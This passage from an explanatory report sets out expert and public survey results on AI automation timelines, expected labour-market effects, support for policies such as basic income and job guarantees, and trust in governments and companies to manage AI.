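*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the episode gives other countries a strong incentive to develop advanced models of their own. A national model lowers a firm's exit cost only if it is better than the firm's existing alternatives. If a firm could earn 80 by running an open-weight model on its own computers, a national model that let it earn 75 would be useless as a fallback while the open model remained available. The national model would become useful if foreign developers stopped publishing open models, or if a country's public services needed a model whose training they could inspect. It would also need chips,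 which most countries import from companies subject to US government rules.

Hua's results suggest that a fallback for ordinary programming can be weaker than the newest model, and therefore much cheaper to provide. Organisations that defend computer systems may need something closer to the best, and so far their main protection has been a place on Washington's list of approved users. That list helped American organisations get Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did, but the official who had removed their access still controlled it.

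## Surveys: what experts expect and what the public wants

Researchers have also asked experts what they expect from an economy that runs on AI, and members of the public what they want from it. The answers show what people believe and which policies they would support today, but no respondent has lived in such an economy. Changing a question slightly can move the expected date of full automation by decades.

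### When AI could do nearly every job

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers do not reflect the progress of the following year and a half.

Some respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate was 2042. Others estimated when engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their estimate was 2098.

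An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the dates are 56 years apart. Perhaps a question about tasks makes people think of short exercises, while one about occupations makes them think of a surgeon or a judge. Both questions are about what machines could do, and employers might take years to adopt the machines, so neither date is a forecast of when people would lose their jobs.

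The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI differently, as a system that is on sale and outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. If an accountant costs $50 an hour, an AI accountant that costs $250 an hour would count, though few employers would choose it.

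The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80 percent and a slightly earlier date, 2047. Because the experts' date assumes that AGI arrives this century, it implies only a 40 percent overall chance by 2050. The experts' other answers imply a 60 percent overall chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

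| What AI must be able to do | Who answered | Date with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| Nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |

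Some researchers think AGI is already here if it is defined less strictly. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Twenty-two percent said it already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is small, and a system could meet this definition without being able to do every job or being cheap enough to replace anyone.

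### What economists expect to happen

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI's capabilities from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave an overall forecast for the US economy and separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The researchers warned respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might still delay its use.

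The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

| Measure | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

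Even with rapid progress, economists expect most households to keep living on wages. Their growth forecasts imply output in 2050 of $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. At the labour shares in the table, workers would earn about $24.6 trillion of the first figure and $21.9 trillion of the second. Total wages would be about 13 percent higher with rapid progress, and capital income about 38 percent higher. Households would depend more on capital income, but wages would not collapse as they do in some growth models.

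Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance on average. To explain their forecasts, they often noted that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and they also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause roughly half of the fall in participation under rapid progress, equivalent to about 10 million lost workers. Ageing and other trends would cause the rest.

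The economists' forecasts were much more uncertain than the median alone shows. When the researchers pooled the individual forecasts, they found roughly a 14 percent chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, fewer than 45 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. About 40 percent of the spread in participation forecasts came from economists disagreeing about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.2 percent came from their disagreeing about how fast AI would improve. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. So an economist could accept that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks and still expect people to keep their jobs. Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may be due to economists imagining different AI capabilities when they assumed "rapid" progress.

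These forecasts do not directly contradict the growth models, because the rapid scenario does not include AI that can do all work. Respondents also saw historical data alongside the questions, which may have made their answers closer to past trends.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In 2016 they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for automating all occupations also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098 in 2024. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but such large revisions suggest that the dates in the earlier surveys were too late, or at least that respondents had little idea when to expect either development.

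Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The experts probably underestimated progress on this test, though a model can do well on software tasks without being able to replace programmers.

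The American public made the opposite mistake. In 2018 Americans expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. People still do most work, but one failed prediction cannot refute a forecast that gave only even odds. Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who mostly moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

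Low response rates are another weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, about 3 percent. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably put off busy people, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the especially well-known group. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those who took part. About 10 percent of invited researchers answered the AI Impacts survey. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that the survey drew its names from.

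### What the public fears and supports

In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Economists expect a different pattern in their rapid forecast for 2050, with white-collar jobs still making up about a fifth of the labour force and skilled trades and industrial jobs shrinking from 13 to 8 percent.

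Experts are also more optimistic than the public. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73 percent of AI experts and 23 percent of US adults expected AI to be good for jobs. The figures come from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey question about AI's effect on how people do their jobs. The gap was smaller when Pew asked about the number of jobs, with 39 percent of experts and 64 percent of the public expecting fewer. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, so many had a professional stake in AI.

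The public is more willing than economists to support large programmes. The table shows how many people in each group of the Karger survey wanted the United States to adopt each of five policies, either unchanged or with minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining | 72% | 69% | 79% |
| Longer and higher unemployment benefits | 62% | 56% | 64% |
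| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 35% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI, paid out to consumers | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 35% | 57% |

The question about basic income mentioned a 15 percent sales tax to pay for it, and 30 percent of the public were opposed. A poll that left out the cost would probably find more support. None of the policies in the survey would give people shares in AI companies, so it does not show whether the public would prefer ownership to payments.

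A majority of the public supports the electricity tax, but it would raise very little money. Economists expect AI to use about 4 percent of US electricity in 2030. At today's total consumption of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours, a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on AI's share would raise about $8 billion a year. That is $30 for each person aged 16 or over, compared with $12,000 for the basic income in the same survey. The tax would raise even less than this because it applies only above a threshold.

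The survey asked about policies without specifying a scenario, so it also didn't measure what people would want if wages disappeared. An economist who opposes a basic income today might support it then, and some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. The median economist gave a basic income and a job guarantee each less than a 1 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Many respondents expected governments to act once disruption was visible, but political models suggest that people might have less power to demand help by then.

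### Whom people trust to share the gains

In the 2024 Pew survey, 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures imply that between 21 and 59 percent trusted neither.

People may rely on AI even if they distrust it. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults in October 2025, 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

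Many experts also worry about who will hold power. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged each of five risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even after cost-effective countermeasures. Power centralisation was one of the five, and inequality and unemployment together were another. But the study counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is only about a third of 1 percent of yearly US output. In the Cybernews poll, 28 percent of researchers chose structural effects, such as a few companies gaining too much power, as the main danger, while 38 percent chose malicious use, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

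People who trust neither companies nor the government have reason to doubt most of the policies on offer, since companies would have to honour windfall clauses and politicians would have to keep funding yearly payments. Such people might prefer shares in their own name, or equal payments under a published formula, because they could easily tell if someone had cheated them, though even these would depend on courts and tax officials. But people who distrust the government as a regulator may still want its help. In the Karger survey, 57 percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, which would give the state a large role in people's lives.

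Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. PC Gamer, summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that Americans trusted their own government the least, while optimism about AI was highest in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. The trust ranking depends on which countries a survey includes. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89 percent of Indians and 22 percent of Greeks.

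In countries that import AI, trusting the national government may not be enough, because a foreign government can cut off the supply. Malaysians could vote to tax AI sales and share the proceeds fairly, but the US government would still decide whether their supplier could keep serving them. Across the countries in the Pew survey, a median of 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 27 percent trusted China to do so.
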